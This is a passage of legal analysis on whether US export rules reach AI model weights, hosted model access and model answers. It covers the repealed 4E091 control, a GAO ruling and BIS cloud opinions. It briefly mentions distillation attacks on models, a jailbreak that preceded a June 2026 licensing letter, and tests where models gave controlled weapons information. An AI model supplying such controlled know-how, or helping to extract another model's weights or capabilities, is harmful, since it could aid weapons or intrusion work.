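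Even a clear release would not usually require a licence while the weights are EAR99. A letter from BIS to the lab could change that immediately, as one to Anthropic did in June. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would reach a lab's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers. He warns that in the long term it would make it very difficult for American AI companies to secure the foreign talent they depend on. His concern about foreign staff in the United States assumes that weights are technology. If they were object code, the deemed-export rule would have provided no basis for the part of the June 12 letter that covered those employees' access to the weights.

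Labs would gain less from the object-code reading than this suggests. An engineer who works on a model's weights usually also sees its inference code, its training code and internal notes on how the lab built it. The code is source code, and the notes may well be technology even if the weights are not. If she takes a laptop containing the weights to Toronto, the lab still has to treat the trip as an ordinary export.

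### Weights as EAR99

As long as weights are EAR99, a lab can sell a copy of its most capable model to a bank in Germany without a licence. The control list alone would not stop it from sending a copy to an ordinary company in China, though it would need a licence to send that company the advanced chips best suited to running the model. Because weights have no ECCN, there is a large gap in the written rules, which the controls on embargoed destinations, end users and end uses only partly fill.

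Commerce can fill more of the gap by letter. Mayer Brown summarises the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited in June as letting BIS require a licence for "any item subject to the EAR", which includes EAR99 items. If the provision's other conditions are met, Commerce can therefore restrict the shipment of weights abroad without deciding whether they are technology or software. It would still have to decide that to restrict a foreign engineer's access to the weights in San Francisco.

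## The one control that named model weights, and its repeal

From January 2025 to November 2026, the Commerce Control List had an entry for the weights of the largest closed models. The entry, ECCN 4E091, set a numerical threshold and required a licence for every country. Two days before exporters had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the entry, but BIS left it in the regulations for another 18 months. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026.

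### What BIS listed

BIS created the entry in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about advanced chips. BIS reasoned that an adversary might obtain or reconstruct a model's architecture and supporting code, but could not use the model without its weights or train new weights without thousands of advanced chips. Someone who had the weights could also remove the developer's safeguards more easily, and a leak might be impossible to reverse because anyone can copy a file.

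The entry covered the "parameters" (all the values a model learns in training) of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". BIS used this threshold, a hundred trillion trillion calculations, as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more computation generally perform better. It chose that level because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. BIS expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

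BIS classified the entry as technology, although in the same rule it described AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations". Both descriptions can be correct if weights are one component of a program, but that does not explain why the weights belong in a different legal category from the program as a whole.

### Counting a training run

A lab had to count the operations in its main training run and in all later training, including fine-tuning, but could leave out those used to collect and prepare data. BIS gave the example of a simple network layer with N learned parameters. Passing one data item through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D items therefore takes 6ND operations.

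Suppose a lab trains a closed language model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 10 per cent below the threshold, so small changes to the project could affect whether the lab needed a licence.

Training on text generated by other models could add to the count. If more than 10 per cent of the operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the lab had to include the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the lab had to add the operations used to train it. Without this provision, a lab could have used a very large model to train a smaller one and counted only the smaller one's training.

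BIS counted calculations, not file size. A model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token could therefore have a very large file of weights and remain well below the threshold.

| Version of the 500-billion-parameter model | Operations counted | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run only | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Main run, plus fine-tuning that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
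| Main run, with 15 per cent of it on private text from a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train | Just over 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Main run of a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |

Outsiders would have had trouble checking a lab's total. When a developer does not report a figure, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates it from the model's design and data or from the hardware used. Like BIS, it counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, but it records fine-tuning separately, whereas BIS included it in the total. A public estimate slightly below 10²⁶ operations would therefore not have shown that a model was uncontrolled.

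### Open models and weaker closed ones

The entry did not cover published weights. BIS linked this exclusion to the EAR's general treatment of published items, but also defended it as a policy choice, saying that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". This left some doubt about whether BIS thought it had the power to list published weights.

A lab could also train someone else's published weights further and keep the result private. The entry did not cover the new weights unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of the training operations. (BIS's explanation of the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself used the higher number.) For example, if the published model had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a lab could add 2 × 10²⁵ without bringing the new weights under control. The closed model in the table's second row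 had the same total but was controlled because its developer had not started from published weights.

BIS described a further exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one. But the entry used a different test, excluding closed models trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model using the most efficient published training methods.

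If the effective threshold were 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even if its developer's secret methods had made it better than any open model. A closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would be controlled, even if it were worse. Better open models could raise the threshold, but BIS said that improvements in training methods should not lower it.

A lab could apply this test itself using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS for a classification. When BIS issued the rule, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exclusion probably made no difference at first.

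### Licences and exceptions

The licence requirement applied to every destination, including close allies. BIS would presume that it should refuse an application if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, among them Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan and Taiwan.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI policy documents, includes an exception for companies headquartered in the listed places. They could receive controlled weights without a licence if they kept them outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and stored them in a facility that met BIS's security standards. The standards included vetting staff, keeping the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and having no windows in the main server areas.

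The American lab in case (a) could therefore have copied its weights to its own server in Ireland without applying for a licence, if the server was secure enough. The lab in case (b) would not ordinarily have needed a licence for its engineer in San Francisco either. BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, wherever those employees came from. The June 12 letter had no such exemption, so it was stricter on Anthropic's foreign staff than the general rule would have been.

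### Weights trained abroad and the warning to cloud companies

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some weights that had never been in the United States. It treated a data centre as a plant that manufactures weights, and its chips and servers as major components of that plant. If the chips and servers were subject to the EAR and fell under certain chip and computer entries, any weights produced there that met the description in 4E091 were also subject to the EAR.

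A French company that trained a very large closed model in Paris on American-designed AI chips might therefore have had to check US law before sending the weights to Brazil. The company could not have avoided the control by later fine-tuning or compressing the model on uncontrolled equipment.

American cloud companies were also expected to watch for exports by customers in the United States. A Brazilian firm's US subsidiary, for example, might rent chips in Virginia, train a model there and take delivery of the weights. The weights would not have left the country, but BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send them to its parent. It added this situation to its "red flags", the warning signs that exporters should investigate. A cloud provider that assisted such a customer was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for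 a licence where one was required or tell the customer to do so. A provider that did nothing risked liability for aiding a violation.

### What the entry left open

The entry covered only the transfer of a model's weights. It did not cover the model's architecture, source code or answers, though another entry might cover a particular piece of code or information.

BIS also wrote that it was imposing no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. It wanted foreign customers to keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. Its guidelines for approved foreign data centres permitted such access, and would have prohibited it only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. The guidelines required data centres to limit how fast information could leave through any interface to the weights, to stop customers from extracting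 them. The Canadian developer in case (c) could have kept sending prompts.

This was a decision about what one rule would restrict. BIS did not rule that hosted access can never be an export.

### In force but not enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 to meet the security standards for storing weights. On 13 May the new administration announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

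In the webpage version of its announcement, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version, dated a day earlier, it said it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. On paper, then, the licence requirement for weights began to bind exporters on 15 May 2025, and they were relying on officials' promise to ignore violations.

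BIS was more careful when it suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. According to the BIS extension notice, the agency published a formal stay in November 2025 and extended it a year later. A stay suspends the legal requirement itself, so exporters do not have to rely on officials choosing not to enforce it.

The licence requirement for weights was still in the regulations when GAO checked them in April 2026, and BIS did not remove the weights entry until November. People often describe the entry as already gone by that summer. AGORA, for example, labelled the whole rule "now defunct" before BIS had repealed it.

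In the June 12 letter, Lutnick relied on other powers rather than 4E091, which would have suited his purpose badly. Even if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 met its threshold, the entry would not have restricted customers' prompts, and it exempted most of Anthropic's foreign staff. Citing it would also have meant enforcing a rule that Commerce had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Commerce has not said whether these points influenced the choice.

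### The GAO decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a special procedure for rejecting it.

GAO found in its 12 May 2026 decision (B-337935) that the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule was not yet a final action, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out. But GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit that policy to Congress.

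Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that Commerce had gone beyond setting priorities because it had set aside an entire regulation for everyone. GAO contrasted this with a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting every illegal border crossing, which changed how officials used existing law but not what the law required. GAO also cited Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

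The contrast is open to question, because GAO itself held that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. On paper, exporters' duties had not changed any more than immigration law had. GAO answered that those duties no longer operated in practice, which is reasonable because the agency that issued the rule had told everyone to disregard it.

GAO's decision confirms that the entry was still law a month before the June 12 letter. GAO did not order Commerce to enforce the rule, and it did not consider whether weights are technology. The act exempts rules that address an identified company and its particular circumstances, so, oddly, Commerce probably had to notify Congress that it would not enforce a control on weights, but not that it was restricting Anthropic's models.

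### The removal in November 2026

BIS removed the entry through the interim final rule of 19 November 2026, which mainly covers remote use of chips. The repeal took effect immediately, though the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. In the rule's summary, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that it was now formalising the rescission announced in May 2025. Neither the summary nor the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions model weights.

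BIS repealed only part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept the licence exception for companies that make advanced chips and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, but not the entry for weights.

On one reading, the repeal returned weights to EAR99, the default under BIS's classification rules. This follows almost automatically for weights that only 4E091 described. A lab could go further and argue that BIS has decided weights should not be subject to a general licence requirement, because it dropped a detailed control on them while keeping other parts of the same rule.

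On the other reading, BIS remains free to control weights. In its summary of the repeal, it did not disclaim jurisdiction over them or withdraw its earlier findings about the danger of letting them spread. The June 12 letter is also evidence that the repeal was not a decision that weights are harmless, since Commerce imposed a worldwide licence requirement on two models while it was already refusing to enforce 4E091.

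The two readings are mostly compatible. The EAR99 reading correctly describes what a lab may do today with most shipments. The other reading is about future controls, since BIS can still write a new entry to replace the repealed one or use its other powers over EAR99 items. The lab's broader argument, that BIS has made a lasting decision against controlling weights, is weak. The repealed framework was mostly about chips, and BIS described the repeal as formalising the rescission announced in May 2025, when Commerce objected to the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole.

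However, BIS did lose some of its reach over weights trained abroad, because its claim to them covered only items described in 4E091. The French company's weights are now outside the EAR while they remain abroad, unless another rule on foreign-made items covers them. They are not even EAR99, so BIS cannot restrict them by sending the company a letter that applies only to items subject to the EAR.

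## Whether using a hosted model is an export

A customer abroad who uses a hosted model gets replies, but the weights stay on a server in the United States. The question is whether the lab exports the model by letting the customer use it, apart from anything a reply might contain.

Most of the people who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had only sent it prompts. If prompting a model is not an export, reexport or transfer, the June 12 letter applied to copies of the weights and to the foreign staff who worked on them, but hardly to Anthropic's ordinary customers.

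### What counts as an export

Under § 734.13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, exporting a model could mean either "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" or a deemed export, which covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country.

Which definition applies depends on where the customer is. If she is in Toronto, the government has to show that the lab sent the model out of the United States, but if she is a Canadian student in Boston, it has to show that the lab released or transferred technology or source code to her. When BIS rewrote the definitions in 2016, a commenter asked it to add "release" to the first one, and BIS declined because it treats release as a separate concept.

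Release can still matter for the customer in Toronto, because a company can send technology abroad by explaining it on the phone. Under § 734.15, technology or source code can be released through an inspection that "reveals" it, or through an oral or written exchange. A chat with a model is a written exchange in the everyday sense, but it would release the model only if it conveyed the model's own technology or source code, which a reply about French verbs does not do.

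BIS explained in its 2016 rule that briefly seeing a piece of equipment does not necessarily "reveal" how to build it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because it discloses nothing. For example, no release occurs if a foreign engineer has a password to a folder of designs but has never looked at them.

Harvard Law Review relies on this passage to argue that prompting a model is not a release. The passage does not fit this case exactly, because the customer's use is actual, not just potential. She has full use of the model's capabilities even though she cannot open the file of weights. The lab's stronger argument is that a release has to reveal technology, and someone can use a model for years without learning how it works.

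BIS also explained in the 2016 rule that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. One covers US persons' support for missiles and for chemical or biological weapons, and the other covers servicing an item in connection with a violation. But BIS added that it regulates exports of commodities, software and technology whether or not they accompany a service, so a lab that calls its product a service is still subject to the EAR if it exports any of these.

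The words "otherwise transferring" let the government argue for a slightly broader definition of export. A commenter found them confusing, but BIS kept them to show that a release is only one kind of transfer. Commerce could therefore argue that a lab can transfer technology without revealing it, such as by handing a foreign engineer a drive that she has not yet opened. A customer who uses a hosted model receives nothing comparable to that drive.

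### The cloud computing opinions

Cloud computing companies faced a similar question long before AI labs did. BIS answered three of their enquiries in advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how it thinks the rules apply to the facts a company has described. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS was then the only one of the main export agencies to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

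The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) wrote the first opinion about businesses that let customers store data or run programs on shared computers. Customers had to download some software to connect, most of it open source, and the provider could not see what they were running. BIS answered that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The EAR would cover any unpublished software the provider also sent, and any unpublished manuals or advice on using the system.

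BIS also answered four further questions from the enquirer. It said that the provider was not the exporter of data that users stored or produced, because the users got the main benefit from moving it. One licence exception barred nationals of certain countries from using particular exported computers, but BIS did not apply that bar where nobody could tell which computers in the pool a user had reached. A provider would still need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. BIS also said that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Seventeen years later, Anthropic shut off two models for all users because it could not check their nationality.

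A hosted model differs in an important way from the service in the 2009 opinion, because an AI lab supplies the program as well as the machines, and the program is what the customer is paying for. In the opinion, the customers supplied the data and chose what to run, and the provider mainly supplied machines.

In the second opinion, from January 2011, BIS considered whether a provider needed deemed-export licences for its foreign network administrators, who might see customers' controlled technology. According to Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), BIS reasoned that a provider that is not an exporter cannot make a deemed export either. The post objected that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed export, whether or not the person giving access exports anything in the ordinary sense. That criticism seems right, because § 734.13 defines a deemed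 export by what the foreign person receives.

Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) adds that the second opinion seems to leave customers responsible for keeping the provider's foreign staff away from their data. The opinion concerned technology that belonged to the provider's customers, so it is of little help to an AI lab, which owns its model and cannot pass responsibility for exporting it to a customer.

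The third opinion comes closest to a hosted model. A company had asked about online shops whose customers use all of an application's features in the cloud without downloading it, and whether foreign governments would need a licence to use certain restricted encryption software this way. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. It therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence, even for the restricted encryption software, if the server was in the United States. BIS also found that there would be no reexport if a company lawfully sent the software to a server abroad and foreign governments used it there.

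Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that someone using a hosted program works with it exactly as if she had installed it on her own computer. So BIS had already considered a customer who gets the full benefit of a controlled program without getting a copy, and had found that the program was not exported.

However, BIS also wrote in the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context", without identifying the technology. According to an article in the National Law Review, BIS was warning that a cloud service can export technology even when it sends no software. The article also says that some services load code into the memory of the user's computer to run faster, and that this code is an export.

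Because of the reservation, it matters again whether weights are software or technology. If they are software, the 2014 opinion answers the question almost directly. If they are technology, which is the better reading for a file of weights on its own, Commerce can say that the opinion left the point open. Commerce has little room for that argument, because under either classification the server still processes the customer's data and returns a result, and the weights stay where they are. BIS may have meant only that the processed data, or instructions for using the service, could contain technology.

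An advisory opinion carries less weight than a regulation. Each one answers a specific question, and the 2009 opinion states that any difference in the facts may change the outcome. Under § 734.3, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. Neither the 2009 nor the 2014 opinion mentions AI.

Even so, the opinions are good evidence of how BIS understood its definitions before June 2026. All three still appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions*, a public list of opinions it considers of general interest. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS has consistently found no export when foreign users work remotely with software on a US server, provided that they cannot download it and do not receive any code, licence key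 or controlled technology.

### The distillation argument

The June 12 letter did not explain how a prompt could export a model. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to rely on distillation, in which someone sends a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself often warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities in this way. The best version of the argument has four steps:

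1. A frontier model matters to national security because of its capabilities, such as skill at finding software flaws.
2. A hosted customer gets the use of those capabilities.
3. By distilling the model, the customer can also acquire a lasting copy of them.
4. Letting someone acquire a lasting copy of a technology's capabilities amounts to releasing the technology.

The first two steps are largely true, but they do not show that an export has occurred. The EAR control the movement of items, and people can benefit from an item that never moves. For example, a foreign manufacturer might send metal to an American workshop, which shapes it with a controlled machine tool and sends back finished parts. The workshop has not exported the tool, even though the manufacturer has benefited from it. The parts themselves may need a licence, and so may a model's replies.

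The third step needs qualifying. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the original's answers, but it does not recover the original's weights. It also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet learns nothing that would let her build a rival model. The argument might justify a control on customers who query a model on an industrial scale, but the June 12 letter applied to every foreign person and, on Commerce's reading, from the first prompt.

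The fourth step conflicts with BIS's 2016 explanation that a release occurs when technology is revealed to a foreign person. A customer who could distil a model but has not done so has at most potential access.

Some customers do distil models. In the 2016 rule, BIS concluded that a person who uses a password to take technology from a database, or hacks in to get it, causes the release, not whoever put the technology there. By analogy, a foreign lab that distils an American model against the provider's wishes would be responsible for any release. The provider could also be liable if it conspired with the distiller or knew that a violation would follow. A US lab that discovers systematic copying therefore has a reason to cut the customer off, assuming that the customer is taking "technology" at all. But one customer's copying does not imply that the lab needed a licence to serve the others.

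A Harvard Law Review essay also compares access to a model with access to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though the work is difficult and inefficient. The deemed-export rule still lets a company give object code to foreign persons in the United States. The essay argues that if the chance of reconstruction does not make this a release, the chance of distillation should not make access to a model a release either.

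The analogy has limits. BIS wrote an exemption for object code into the deemed-export rule but has written none for hosted models. The exemption also doesn't cover shipments abroad, so it supports the argument less well for the customer in Toronto than for the student in Boston. Commerce could also reply that distillation is more practical than reconstructing source code. But a hosted customer receives only answers, whereas a person with object code has the whole program. The analogy is still persuasive on its intended point, that being able to extract something is different from having received it.

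### Software keys

Commerce may have a better argument, based on the text of § 734.19, that does not depend on distillation. Under a provision dating from December 2024, a key that allows someone to use software needs the same authorisation as the software itself. Developers who connect their own programs to a hosted model normally identify themselves with a string of characters called an API key. Commerce could argue that sending this key to a developer abroad requires a licence whenever sending the model would. BIS's traditional position on remote use, as Wiley describes it, does not rule out this argument because it applies only to users who receive no licence key.

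The argument has two problems. First, the provision refers to the "initial export" of software and its associated key, which suggests a key for a copy the user already has. An API key only lets its holder send requests to a copy that belongs to someone else. Second, Commerce would have to treat the model as software here, while its case against access by Anthropic's foreign staff depends on treating the weights as technology. It might defend both positions by distinguishing the running system from the weights, but the June 12 letter simply referred to "models".

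A related rule on passwords and decryption keys is less useful to Commerce. It applies to information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, but a customer's login lets her use the model without giving her access to the decrypted weights.

### The House bill

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give Commerce express power over remote access to controlled items. Critics of the June order can argue that the House would not have voted for this power if Commerce already had it.

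That inference is weak, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. A vote by one chamber in 2026 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant when it enacted ECRA in 2018. At most, the vote suggests that many members thought the power was missing or uncertain, which is consistent with BIS's advisory opinions but adds little to them.

Sanctions law is a more useful comparison. The 2009 opinion warned that providers might need a Treasury licence to serve certain countries or people, even though the EAR did not cover the service. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to certain "cloud-based services". These sanctions rest on a different, broader statute, and it is far from clear that Commerce could interpret "release" to cover such services.

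### How BIS controlled remote use of chips

The rule of November 2026 is better evidence than the House bill because it comes from BIS, the agency that wrote the definitions. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, so it required a licence for the chips. If remote use were itself an export, BIS could instead have required a licence for renting out the computing power.

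That requirement, in the new § 744.24, applies when the exporter knows that a data centre will supply more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together the totals for data centres that are networked to work as a single whole. Two sites networked this way that supplied such customers with 7 million and 6 million units would therefore exceed the threshold.

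The rule can also apply when no chip moves. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys chips to serve local businesses and later rents most of the capacity to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it took no part in the original export. A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions".

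The rule's elaborate approach to controlling remote computing suggests that remote computing was not already an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as further aligning its protections for remote access with its controls on physical shipment, which implies that the two had differed. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

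The rule supports the view that remote use is not in itself an export, but does not prove it. BIS may have chosen its approach for practical reasons, since the data centres are abroad and American chips give it a familiar basis for jurisdiction over whoever holds them. Morrison Foerster also reports that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centre projects involving remote access by Chinese and similar companies, so BIS did not concede that all such access had been lawful.

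The new section could indirectly affect some hosted models. If an American lab runs a model in Singapore and a Chinese company sends it enormous numbers of prompts, the data centre is arguably supplying computing power "to or for" that company. BIS's stated aim covers running advanced models as well as training them. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption suggests BIS thought running a finished application for such a company might otherwise count. A model that runs in Virginia appears to be outside the rule, because its chips are not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country.

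### The developer in Canada

In case (c), a developer in Canada sends prompts to a model on servers in the United States. Under the current rules, the lab has probably not exported the model, because it has not sent the weights out of the country and the model's replies do not reveal them. The developer is in much the same position as the foreign user of a cloud application in the 2014 opinion. Even if prompting were an export, the lab would not ordinarily need a licence, because a general-purpose model would normally be EAR99 and Canada is not a restricted destination.

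A letter from BIS could remove the second protection by requiring a licence for an EAR99 item. It would not affect the first unless BIS could also redefine an export by letter. The June 12 letter used the ordinary terms "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer", so whether it applied to the developer depended on what those terms already meant. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it rejected Commerce's reading and was wrong, so its decision to cut off customers does not show that it agreed with that reading.

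The answer can change if the lab does more than return replies, or if it knows what the developer is working on.

| Change to case (c) | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer installs an unpublished program from the lab to connect to the model | The lab exports that program, though it may not need a licence |
| A lab engineer sends her unpublished technical details to fix a fault | The lab exports the details if they are technology |
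| The lab runs the model on its own server in Ireland | The lab exported the weights when it copied them to Ireland, but her prompts are not a reexport |
| The lab knows that its service will directly assist her work on a chemical weapon | The lab needs a licence for the service, even without an export |

Now suppose the developer visits San Francisco as a tourist and sends the same prompt from her hotel. The reply no longer has to leave the country, so only the deemed-export rule can apply, which makes the government's case harder. Commerce could treat the model as technology or any kind of software when the customer is abroad, but for a foreign visitor it has to identify technology or source code, because the rule exempts object code. It also has to show a release or some other transfer, and the developer sees no more of the model in San Francisco than she did in Canada. The Harvard Law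 Review concludes that without a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict access for foreign nationals inside the United States.

The foreign engineer in case (b) is in a different position because she can open the weights file. If she uses the public version of the same model on her phone at home, the lab has probably not made a deemed export.

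## Whether a model's answers can be controlled technology

A customer abroad who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights. Commerce could therefore consider whether each answer is an export, without deciding whether access to the model is one. On this theory, a lab exports technology when its model gives an engineer in Brazil instructions for making a controlled component, just as it would if an employee emailed her the instructions.

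Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this theory. It argues that export law controls information based on what it is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. The definition of technology supports this because it covers information necessary to make or use an item and does not mention an author. Rozenshtein is more cautious and says only that the definition "arguably" extends to a model's outputs.

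For an answer to need a licence under the control list, five conditions must all hold:

1. The answer concerns an item on the Commerce Control List.
2. It contains information peculiar to the features that put the item on the list.
3. Nobody has already published that information.
4. The recipient is abroad, or is a foreign person in the United States, and the list requires a licence for the relevant country.
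5. The provider is legally responsible for the export.

### Information about a listed item

Most answers have nothing to do with a listed item. Instructions for repairing a bicycle may be technology, but they are EAR99 because the list does not cover bicycles.

An answer about a listed item may be uncontrolled too. Under BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the list controls technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled features. Suppose the list covers a type of laboratory equipment only if it has a certain containment feature. A general account of how the equipment works would not be controlled, but unpublished instructions for building that feature might be. If so, they would stay controlled even if the customer wanted them for a product with lighter controls.

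Under entries that set no performance level, even small details can count as required technology. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" as required, "regardless of significance".

A model's answer can also be wrong. A false instruction is not necessary for making anything, so it should not count as technology, even if it looks alarming. But the provider often cannot tell whether an answer is correct without building the item.

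The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for anything subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, which BIS can infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A lab therefore could not protect itself by ignoring its own monitoring system's warnings about a customer.

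### Answers drawn from published material

Models learn largely from public text, and published information is generally outside the EAR. Just Security gives three reasons why a model's answers may still fall under the EAR. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no single source contained. Some of its training data may not meet the legal tests for publication. And a private reply to one customer does not itself publish the information it contains.

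Only the point about combining facts matters much under the EAR. The EAR count anything on an unrestricted public website as published, so much of the training data would qualify. A private reply does not need to be a publication if the same information is already public elsewhere. The hard cases are answers that combine published information into something new, and the EAR do not specify how much a model must add before the result is new.

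The Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation, tested models from four leading American developers, according to Just Security. It worked with an expert who had classified items for the State Department. Every model produced information that the State Department's weapons regulations would probably control, in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks.

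These results support the theory less directly than they seem to. The tests concerned the weapons regulations, whose exclusion for public information is narrower than the one in the EAR, so Commerce might not control some of the same answers. The testers also did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

### Recipients and exporters

Providing an answer is more clearly a release than providing access to a model. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the provider obviously releases each answer to the user.

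The difficulty is knowing who the user is. In Just Security's example, the same information may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may need one for a South African in the United States, and may be off limits to a Russian in Russia. Users can also disguise their location and identity.

It is also uncertain who the exporter is. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". Just Security argues that the company that develops and runs a closed model is the exporter, because it chooses the safeguards and decides who gets access. The argument is less clear when another company builds a chatbot on the developer's model and deals with the customers itself.

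BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing treated users as the exporters of their own data, which suggests that an AI lab is not the exporter of its model's answers. But the lab's own system composes those answers, so the lab seems more like an engineering consultant than a company that rents out computing power.

Just Security adds that civil liability under export law is strict, meaning the government does not have to prove fault, so a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the lab. But strict liability does not determine who made the export. A lab could argue that a jailbreaker causes the release, as a hacker does under BIS's 2016 rule. Unlike a hacker who breaks into a system its owner meant to keep closed, however, the jailbreaker uses a service that the lab chose to offer.

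### A question about cyber intrusion

Suppose a foreign customer asks a model for help breaking into computers. The control list has entries related to "intrusion software", which is designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and which takes or changes data or makes the machine run instructions supplied from outside. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain what the entries cover.

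| Unpublished content of the answer | Status under the cyber entries |
|---|---|
| A description of a flaw in a program | Not covered |
| Working code that exploits the flaw | Not covered, and normally EAR99 |
| Technology for developing intrusion software | Covered by 4E001 |
| The same technology, sent to those responsible for fixing the flaw so that they can fix it | Not covered, and normally EAR99 |
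| A program specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software | Covered by 4D004 |

The finished exploit is thus uncontrolled, while an explanation of how to develop one may need a licence. (Military exploits may fall under the State Department's rules instead.)

The known flaws and the one demonstration exploit that Anthropic acknowledged would not be listed cybersecurity items under BIS's own explanation. To justify the June 12 letter by the jailbreak that preceded it, Commerce would have to show that the model also supplied, or could supply, controlled know-how or tools.

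Even a covered answer may not need a licence application. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the entries require a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies. One exception covers most private customers outside countries of concern, provided the exporter has no reason to know that the customer will attack systems without the owner's permission. The Canadian developer in case (c), and often a French company, could therefore receive the development instructions without a licence.

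### A question about biological agents, and the effect on safety testing

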